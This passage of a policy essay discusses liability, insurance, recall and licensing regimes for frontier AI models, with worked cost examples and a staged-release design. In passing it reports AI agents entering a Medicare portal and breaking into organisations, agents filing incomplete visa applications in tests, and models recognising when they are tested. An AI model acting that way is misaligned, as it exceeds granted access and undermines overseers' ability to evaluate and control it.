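When a recall can't undo a harm, the developer has to prevent it before release. A later penalty can motivate the developer to do so if the penalty is large enough and the developer expects to pay it.

### What developers stand to lose now

American fines are very small for the leading AI companies. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion, roughly that of the leading companies in 2026, earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% is $1.2 billion, which could well affect a decision about release.

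A recall can cost a developer far more than an American fine. If half of that company's revenue came from one model, a suspension as long as Fable 5's 19 days would cost it about $1 billion. The risk of such a loss gives developers a good reason to test a model thoroughly, but also a reason to hide defects. The size of the loss depends on how popular the model is, regardless of whether the developer was careless.

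### Harms larger than the company

Holding a company liable for all the harm it causes may not deter it enough, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $500 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose faces an expected loss of $200 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it will refuse. It would need at least $50 billion at stake for liability to justify the expense.

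The largest developers may have that much, but a bigger catastrophe could ruin them too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence, where a jury may excuse a developer that took care. In his example, a developer with $5 billion can choose among three safety regimes, and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The totals below follow from his figures. The negligence column assumes that a jury would excuse any developer with at least the advanced regime.

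| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | To the developer, strict liability | To the developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

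The comprehensive regime is best for society, but strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic one. Negligence leads it to choose the advanced regime, which is an improvement, but neither rule can get it to choose the comprehensive one. The developer expects to lose only $100 million if it takes no safety measures, so it will never spend $200 million to avoid that loss. If the jury required the comprehensive regime, the developer would go back to the basic one.

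Weil prefers strict liability, partly because some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent, in which case a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless. He has found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour couldn't have been prevented.

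### Reasons not to investigate

Liability can also discourage developers from finding out what their models do. A worrying test result may help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm. It may also prove that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of other dangerous products are also tempted to avoid testing, but Ramakrishnan notes that regulators often push them to test and disclose. He finds the problem especially disturbing for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

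The same incentive can lead developers to publish a model's weights, which is a riskier kind of release. Victims can seldom prove which open-weight model a criminal ran privately, so the developer is less likely to pay.

A developer that already faces ruin may take even greater risks. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion expects to lose a $30 billion lawsuit. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 10% chance of earning $15 billion and surviving, and a 90% chance of doing more harm. Its shareholders will lose everything anyway if it does nothing, so they would favor the rushed release. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI company in financial distress would race even faster to build more powerful systems. A recall authority could at least examine new releases more closely when a developer faces claims it can't pay.

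### When efficient enforcement removes the reason to study harm

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a similar conflict. A company divides a fixed budget between developing a product and studying the harm it might do. Spending more on study makes the company more likely to discover how harmful the product is, but less likely to finish developing it. The regulator can't act until the product is on the market. It can then investigate, ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine that depends on the harm.

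The main, discouraging result is that the company does no early study at all if the government designs the regulator's powers and budget so that the regulator acts efficiently after the product is on sale. When the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value, the regulator leaves the product on sale unless somebody proves that it does too much harm, so evidence can only bring the company a fine or a ban.

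When the expected harm is larger, the regulator bans the product unless somebody shows that the harm is tolerable. In the model, the threat of a ban still doesn't reward the company for studying the harm, because the regulator investigates enough only if it can collect the maximum fine, and that fine takes all the profit the company would earn by avoiding the ban.

A government can restore a company's incentive to study harm by deliberately making enforcement less efficient. It lets the regulator ban products without proof of harm, and it keeps fines below the maximum so that a company with reassuring evidence keeps some profit. In one set of examples, where a product is worth 2 units to society, this approach is worthwhile when the expected harm is 1.65 units but not when it is 1.49. At 1.65, the company spends 38% of its resources on studying harm. If the expected harm is below the product's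 value to consumers, no combination of bans and fines works.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that nobody can easily modify once a harm is discovered, such as asbestos and lead paint. Hosted AI models don't fit that description well. If a developer finds a bypass before release and can block it with a cheap filter, it avoids the harm and the fine and still has a product to sell. Their model fits published weights better, and perhaps also harms caused by the features that make a product profitable, such as a chatbot's ability to make users attached to it.

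The researchers also assume that fines require proof of harm, can't exceed the company's profit, and don't depend on who discovers the harm. A recall statute could impose a much smaller fine when a developer reports the problem itself, which would give developers a reason to look for problems. In the model, everyone learns what the company finds, but a real developer can keep its results secret. The researchers think secrecy would make regulators more cautious, which could increase or reduce companies' incentive to investigate.

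When two companies race for one market, each spends less on studying harm than a company without a rival would. If the company that spends more on development nearly always wins, neither spends anything on studying harm. If luck largely decides the winner, both do some study, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm can be higher than with a single company.

### Charging for a catastrophe in a smaller case

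Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a way to penalize developers for risking catastrophes whose damages would exceed what they could pay. When a model causes a harm small enough to compensate, and the case reveals that its developer had also risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk, even though the catastrophe never happened.

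In the earlier example, the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay by $80 billion, so $800 million of expected harm doesn't affect its decision. Suppose the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that exposes it. Punitive damages of $8 billion for that accident would add the missing $800 million to the developer's expected loss, and the developer would then buy the $500 million precaution. But if the chance of such an accident were only 1%, the damages would have to be $80 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. Because the developer has only $20 billion to lose, punitive damages can add the full $800 million only if the chance of a revealing accident is at least 4%.

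Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly if such warnings were rare. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that developers might eliminate the small accidents without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. A filter that stopped amateurs but not experts could have that effect. He would therefore base the damages largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

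Courts would find the chance of a catastrophe hard to estimate. If a jury's estimate implied a punitive award of $8 billion, but the real chance could be ten times higher or lower, the right award could be anywhere from $800 million to $80 billion. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. An $8 billion award after a $1 million accident would be 8,000 times the compensation.

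A legislature could try to avoid that limit by letting the authority impose a civil penalty. The authority could also impose it after a near miss, when nobody has been injured and so nobody can sue. But to keep developers reporting near misses, it should probably spare those that report promptly and haven't ignored an earlier warning.

### Insurance and shared funds

A government could require developers to carry insurance for damages larger than they could pay themselves. An insurer that expected to lose $800 million on a careless developer would charge at least that much, and the developer would take precautions to get a lower premium. Weil suggested in a talk for the Berkman Klein Center that the required coverage should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

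No insurer sells cover close to the $80 billion in the example. Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models that covers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, so it would take 1,600 such policies to reach that sum. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover of that size doesn't exist.

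Many insurers have instead been trying to avoid AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Insurers normally rely on accidents being independent, but thousands of businesses use the same few models.

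In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that regulators approved more than 80% of requests.

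An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects customers to influence how widely insurers adopt AI exclusions. The law firm Jones Day argues in *AEye on Coverage* (2026) that existing cyber or property policies may still cover some losses involving AI.

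These exclusions have mixed effects on deterrence. A developer without insurance bears its own losses, which strengthens the threat of penalties up to the limit of its assets. But it also loses an outsider with a reason to check its work. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test how frequently a model makes mistakes before they cover it, in effect auditing it. A modest insurance requirement could therefore be useful even if it covered only a small part of a catastrophe. However, an insurer whose losses stop at $50 million has little reason to check whether a model could cause a $100 billion disaster rather than a $1 billion one. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be less able to improve their customers' behaviour than people assume.

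Nuclear power offers another method. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each American reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law limits their liability above that amount.

A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to watch each other. Suppose four rivals each had to contribute up to $10 billion towards the $100 billion catastrophe. Their combined expected loss would be $400 million. With the first developer's $200 million, the total would be $600 million, so the five companies together would gain from the $500 million precaution. They would still need a way to inspect one another and to make the careless company act. The rivals would also pay for a risk they hadn't created. If liability were limited, as it is in the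 nuclear industry, developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit. A fund therefore seems better at compensating victims than at preventing catastrophes.

### Directors, and penalties for not looking

Directors can't pay for a catastrophe either, but they may care a great deal about losing their own homes and savings. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making directors and senior officers personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe and had not employed competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. They could also be liable if the company had left out a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm.

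Both conditions concern decisions that executives control, so a careful executive can avoid the liability. Companies usually insure their directors, which could weaken the threat. But Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion applies to such policies, so an insurer's refusal to cover AI could strengthen deterrence here. Cautious people might also refuse to become directors, leaving the job to less cautious people.

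Ramakrishnan's other main suggestion is to charge a developer extra if it harmed someone and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Suppose a $5 million study has a 20% chance of finding a defect, and reporting the defect would cost the developer $300 million in delays and repairs. The study's expected cost is $65 million. If the developer skips the study and the defect exists, there is a 25% chance that outsiders will discover it and the developer will have to pay $400 million. The expected cost of skipping the study is only $20 million, so the developer won't do it. The extra charge would have to exceed $900 million to make the study the less expensive choice.

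To change that decision, the authority would have to raise the $400 million to more than $1.3 billion. If outsiders could discover half of the defects, $650 million would be enough. Better detection can therefore substitute for heavier penalties, and it works even on a company that couldn't pay $1.3 billion.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully fix the incentives that liability creates. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that strict rules for AI might be premature and that tort law should govern it instead. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging and that developers need legal duties to investigate risks before release, with independent parties checking their work. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives liability the leading role.

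### When the threat is too strong

Heavy penalties can also keep useful products off the market. Suppose a model would bring society $2 billion in benefits and cause $500 million in expected harm, but its developer could earn only $300 million. Society would gain a net $1.5 billion, yet a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $200 million and wouldn't release the model. Punitive damages would make this worse if juries overestimated the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks even negligence liability could discourage valuable releases, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, so judges may need to dismiss weak claims early.

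Liability may also deter developers that estimate harm correctly but not one that underestimates it. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model that would earn $400 million in profit but has a true expected harm of $500 million. Four estimate the harm correctly and don't release their models. The fifth thinks it is $300 million and releases its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction. They see it as a strong reason to require certain precautions of every developer, however safe it thinks its own model is.

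A recall authority can reduce the chilling effect by reserving its heaviest penalties for conduct such as concealing a defect, disobeying an order or failing to investigate, because a developer can avoid those penalties without giving up a useful model. But a penalty for failing to investigate is fair only if the law already specifies what a developer must investigate, and when.

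## Deciding what to require before release, and whether licensing is premature

A law that specifies what developers must investigate before release is no longer purely ex post, and legislators have to decide how much more to require. The main options, from mildest to strictest, would each give a recall authority something different.

| Requirement | What the developer must do before full release | What it adds to a recall regime |
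|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan and test results | A written standard to hold the developer to |
| Independent audit | Let outsiders check that it follows the plan | Evidence that doesn't come only from the developer |
| Required tests without a veto | Run specified tests and report the results | Grounds for an order on the first day, if the model fails |
| Staged release | Start with a few users and add more as evidence accumulates | A chance to find defects while few people are exposed |
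| Licence | Wait for an authority's approval | A way to prevent harms that no later order could undo |

Licensing doesn't remove the need for recall. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators also collect reports of side effects, demand further studies and take approved drugs off the market. The regulator's power to refuse approval gives a company an added reason to test properly, because it can't sell the drug until the regulator has judged the results. The company also has a reason to behave well after approval, because it will need the same regulator to approve its next drug.

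That pressure would be strong in AI. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), Dean Ball says that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. Every week spent waiting for a licence is therefore expensive. Ball has an interest in the question, since he disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI.

### The case for licensing

American drug law started with recall. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but companies didn't need approval before selling them. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how a company shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve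 it. By the time they had recovered the last 234 gallons, more than 100 people were dead. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Salvador thinks AI may be where medicine was just before that disaster. The disaster shows what a recall can't do, but the test that was skipped already existed in 1937, and an outside laboratory found the poison as soon as it checked. AI testers have nothing as reliable for most of the dangers that worry supporters of licensing.

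In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one way to make frontier developers meet safety standards. Some of the co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor.

*Certified Safe* describes a full scheme modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would first need permission, and would have to submit a timetable, its security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities. During training, the regulator would list requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the developer could release it.

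Starting before training is useful because the scheme can then also cover models that developers don't plan to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But Salvador lists two unsolved problems central to the scheme: writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them. Aircraft inspectors have such requirements and tests after decades of studying crashes.

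Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent recent case for licensing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Turan (2026) dates to 10 June. He argues that binding rules were premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws. He now thinks Mythos Preview's hacking skills show that binding rules are no longer premature, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

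His evidence is much stronger for hacking than for the other dangers he wants the tests to cover. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may come soon after. By the standard he applies to 2023, a licence might now be justified for hacking skills but still be premature for biology or loss of control. The best reply is that an engineered pandemic would be far harder to recover from than a cyberattack, so a government should require less evidence before acting on biological risks.

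The proposal that accompanied the essay is milder than the essay. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. It doesn't clearly require the evaluator to finish before a new model goes on sale. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This is closer to a recall regime with a power to block the next model than to a licence for each model.

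Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the law turns out. It had just filed to sell shares to the public, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), and strict rules can protect established companies from new competitors. The framework partly guards against this by covering only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This exempts start-ups and other small companies, including any with a dangerous model.

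OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release, and that policymakers would have to build most of what the scheme needs.

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory review. He wants companies that defend critical infrastructure to get new models first, and decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. He says the United States already vets cars before they reach the public, but carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the example is a better argument for required tests than for a licence.

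### How far AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell asked in 2024 what makes approval work for medicines, and whether frontier AI is similar enough. They describe six conditions.

A regulator needs a definite thing to approve, and AI meets this condition poorly. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model at any time, and customers can change what it does by training it further or connecting it to other software. Ball expects that some models may eventually change by the hour and differ for every user. A law could say which changes require a new review, such as retraining a model or removing one of its filters, but a regulator that reviewed every small change would soon have a backlog.

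The regulator also has to know which companies to watch. This is much easier, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell worried that these companies lacked the compliance departments that banks and drug makers use to deal with their regulators. Since then, state laws have begun to require safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. People who modify open-weight models are much harder to identify.

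The most serious gap is in testing, because AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to make a model misbehave with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Since 2024, testers have learned to measure fairly well how a model attacks a simulated network, but they have more trouble measuring how it will behave in real use, because models have become better at recognising tests.

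Officials must be able to see that a company has carried out its tests. A drug company registers a new drug before studying it in people, and outside doctors and scientists take part in the trials. But an AI developer can test a model in private, and could in principle repeat a test until the model passes. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring developers to register each safety test in advance and report every result. Someone would still have to check that developers did so, and Carpenter and Ezell mention that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

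Licensing also requires that the product be hard to develop in secret. Large training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice them. It is much harder to see how a company uses a finished model on its own servers, and even OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. This is a reasonable worry, but in medicine the European regulators, whose standards were once looser, moved towards the American ones.

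Finally, drug approval relies on other institutions. Doctors decide who gets a drug, and insurers decide which drugs to pay for. No profession plays the doctor's role for chatbots, and many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether.

So AI now roughly meets one of the six conditions, the one about identifying companies. Legislators could do a lot to meet the two about seeing tests and development, but the other three will take longer. Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to learn from milder rules first, but warn that a severe enough disaster during that period might be hard to recover from. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on catastrophic AI risks, paid for their research. If the funding influenced them, it would probably have made them more favourable to strict rules.

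Rules milder than licensing have measurement problems too. Carpenter and Ezell cite Guha and colleagues (2023) on how hard it is to make registration and reporting rules work for AI. An official who can't define a dangerous ability well enough to base a license on it will also struggle to tell developers when to report it.

### Capture, politics and secret criteria

Other critics worry more about the people who would run a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for relying on other controls. Carpenter and Ezell cite him among those who think self-regulation or lawsuits could be enough, and reply that a country can combine these with licensing, as countries do for medicines.

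The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects a licensing agency to end up serving the companies it regulates, or punishing those the government dislikes. It thinks the risk of such punishment is especially high for AI, because models produce speech.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 came close to testing these critics' view. It allowed developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The June order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system.

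Ball argued at the time that it would create one anyway. Within weeks, the government had used export controls against Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. He complained that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, and predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until somebody wrote a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 was back on 1 July and OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 to the public. But he was right about the criteria, which the government still hadn't published when it let Fable 5 return.

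Supporters and opponents of licensing both conclude from this that Congress should act. Sexton thinks the government already has an informal veto, which Congress should replace with a proper procedure. The Cato Institute still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but calls the improvised version "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because officials in a formal process would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals. The episode is good evidence against having no statute. It is weaker evidence about how officials would behave under a statute with published criteria, though it suggests that they will stretch whatever powers they have when they are frightened.

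Anthropic suggests some limits on that discretion. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own opinion of a model. It might also have to persuade a court before acting. These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But they would also give evaluators a lot of power, and developers would have a strong reason to look for lenient ones. To address this, Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators and, at least when the stakes are high, assign the best ones to developers at random.

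### Audits and voluntary promises

Ball would have government-licensed private bodies audit the whole company instead of having officials approve each model. The auditors would first check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, and might eventually write better standards based on what they learned. He accepts that checking a company against its own plan is a limited test, but thinks developers currently know best what a good plan looks like. He is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditor.

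His proposal may be no milder than licensing. He suggests that governments could require the largest developers to hold a certificate in order to operate, which would amount to a licence for the company. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in which state-approved private bodies would certify developers. The original bill would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Illinois made audits compulsory in its SB 315, but that law takes effect only in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

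The federal government instead accepted promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

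The accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it also has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. An auditor could therefore find a serious defect and report it only to the company's board, which would be of very little use to a recall authority.

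Developers can show restraint without a law, as OpenAI did shortly before the accord when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. But the government soon began to doubt that promises were enough. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes the force telling AI labs to report incidents. By 17 October, Clayton was talking about making such reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One of his examples was Anthropic agents that had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department during tests. Less than three weeks after the accord, the administration was considering a legal duty to report, which is among the mildest requirements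 a government can impose.

### What "premature" might mean

People who call licensing premature may mean that good tests don't exist, that no agency could run the system, or that the harm hasn't happened. These objections are often mixed together, but each calls for a different response.

If the tests are unreliable, requiring a licence could do more harm than good. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches half of those but fails 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, a regulator using this test would block 2.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones on average, so about four in five blocked models would be safe. Of the models it approved, 2.8% would be dangerous, compared with 5% if it had approved everything. If the test instead caught 90% of dangerous models and failed only 2% of safe ones, most blocked models would be dangerous, and only about 0.5% of approved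 models would be.

The sensible response is to improve the tests and meanwhile use the poor ones for less drastic decisions. A failed test could lead to a closer examination or a smaller release instead of a ban. A government could also require licenses only for abilities that testers can measure well, without deciding whether licensing is premature for AI as a whole.

Better tests won't help if the problem is the agency running them. The obvious candidate to run them is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which according to Sexton has a budget of $15 million. Ball reports that senior officials dismissed its new director within days, and that much of its staff was reportedly under orders to stop work during part of the crisis over Mythos. If CAISI spent its whole budget on reviewing 20 models a year, it would have $750,000 for each. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million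 a year, enough for $5 million per model. So does the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that published a paper Salvador co-wrote on the subject.

The extra money would be well spent, because in the earlier examples a week without a model cost society about $50 million, more than three times CAISI's present budget. Congress should therefore fund the agency before giving it a veto, and set deadlines for its decisions. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had 60 days to reject a drug. A similar deadline for AI would stop a slow agency from blocking models by doing nothing, but would let some dangerous models through if the agency were too small to review them in time.

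The third objection, that the harm hasn't happened, is partly out of date. AI agents have broken into real organisations, although Sexton accepts that the catastrophic effects are "still theoretical". Whether to wait for proof of catastrophic effects depends on how much of the harm a recall could undo.

Waiting can also lead to worse regulation. Late in 2025, a leaked draft of an executive order called catastrophic AI risk a "purely speculative suspicion", according to Ball. About seven months later, the same administration was using a law written for exports to restrict models. Even people who doubt the danger have a reason to want the procedure written in advance, because a frightened government will otherwise invent one. Congress could pass a licensing law now that applies only once a model reaches a published threshold, such as the ability to take over a defended network by itself.

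### A combined design

A regime could combine tests, a small release, reporting and recall, and use licensing only for irreversible decisions. Suppose a developer expects 50 million users for a new hosted chatbot that is also very good at finding software flaws.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer's staff and outside evaluators | Required tests completed, and a successful rehearsal of a shutdown |
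| Small release | 500,000 randomly chosen people, with the hacking skills switched off, and 50 vetted security companies, with them on | No more than three serious failures detected in a week |
| Wide release | Everyone, though only the vetted companies get the hacking skills | A separate decision on the hacking skills |
| Published weights | Anyone, permanently | None, because nobody can reverse this stage |

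The limit of three detected failures comes from a ceiling that the authority would publish in advance. Suppose the authority tolerates one serious failure, such as encouraging a suicidal user, per million conversations. If each of the 500,000 people has five conversations a day, the model will hold 17.5 million in a week. A model exactly at the ceiling would fail about 17 or 18 times, and monitors that caught half of the failures would detect about nine. If failures are independent, this model would have about a 2.5% chance of three or fewer detected failures. A model ten times safer would pass about 99% of the time.

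The small release also limits the damage from a bad model. If the model failed once in 100,000 conversations, there would be about 25 failures on the first day, and monitors would detect about a dozen. The authority could stop the release that evening. A full release would have led to 2,500 failures that day.

If a week's delay again costs $50 million, the authority shouldn't demand one for every update. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of a serious defect, and the small release would reveal 90% of such defects. The delay is worthwhile only if a defect would otherwise do more than about $1.1 billion of harm. If the government values each life at $10 million, a defect that does $600 million of other harm before a recall would also have to cause about 50 deaths to justify the delay. The three-month test in the earlier example was justified only if a defect would cause 2,340 deaths. A staged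 release therefore makes sense for a new model with much greater abilities, while a small change to an old one could go straight to everyone, with the usual reporting.

Counting failures is a poor way to measure the risk from the model's hacking skills, since 50 vetted companies are unlikely to attack anyone. The authority could instead give outside testers 500 hours to get around the model's safeguards. It would let the public use the skills if the testers found no bypass that helped an attacker more than the best open-weight model could. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models in hacking by four to seven months, so the authority should review the restriction after four months.

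The developer would send its report at the end of the week, and the authority would have a few days to object, giving its reasons publicly. If it didn't object, the developer could go ahead. Making wider release depend on the report matters because companies lose interest in promised studies once a product is fully on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further study.

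The authority could order the developer back to an earlier stage at any point. It would need this power mainly for harms that take longer than a week to appear. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might develop over months, and a model that behaved well while few people used it might behave differently later. Reporting would therefore have to continue as long as the model was in use.

Publishing a model's weights is different because the developer can't return to an earlier stage of release. If the model has passed the danger threshold, the developer should need the authority's explicit approval, not just the absence of an objection. Evaluators would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads it can remove them. This requirement is a full licence, with all the problems of bad tests and political pressure that critics of licensing describe. But it would apply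 to few decisions, and if the authority wrongly refused approval, the public could still use the model on the developer's servers.
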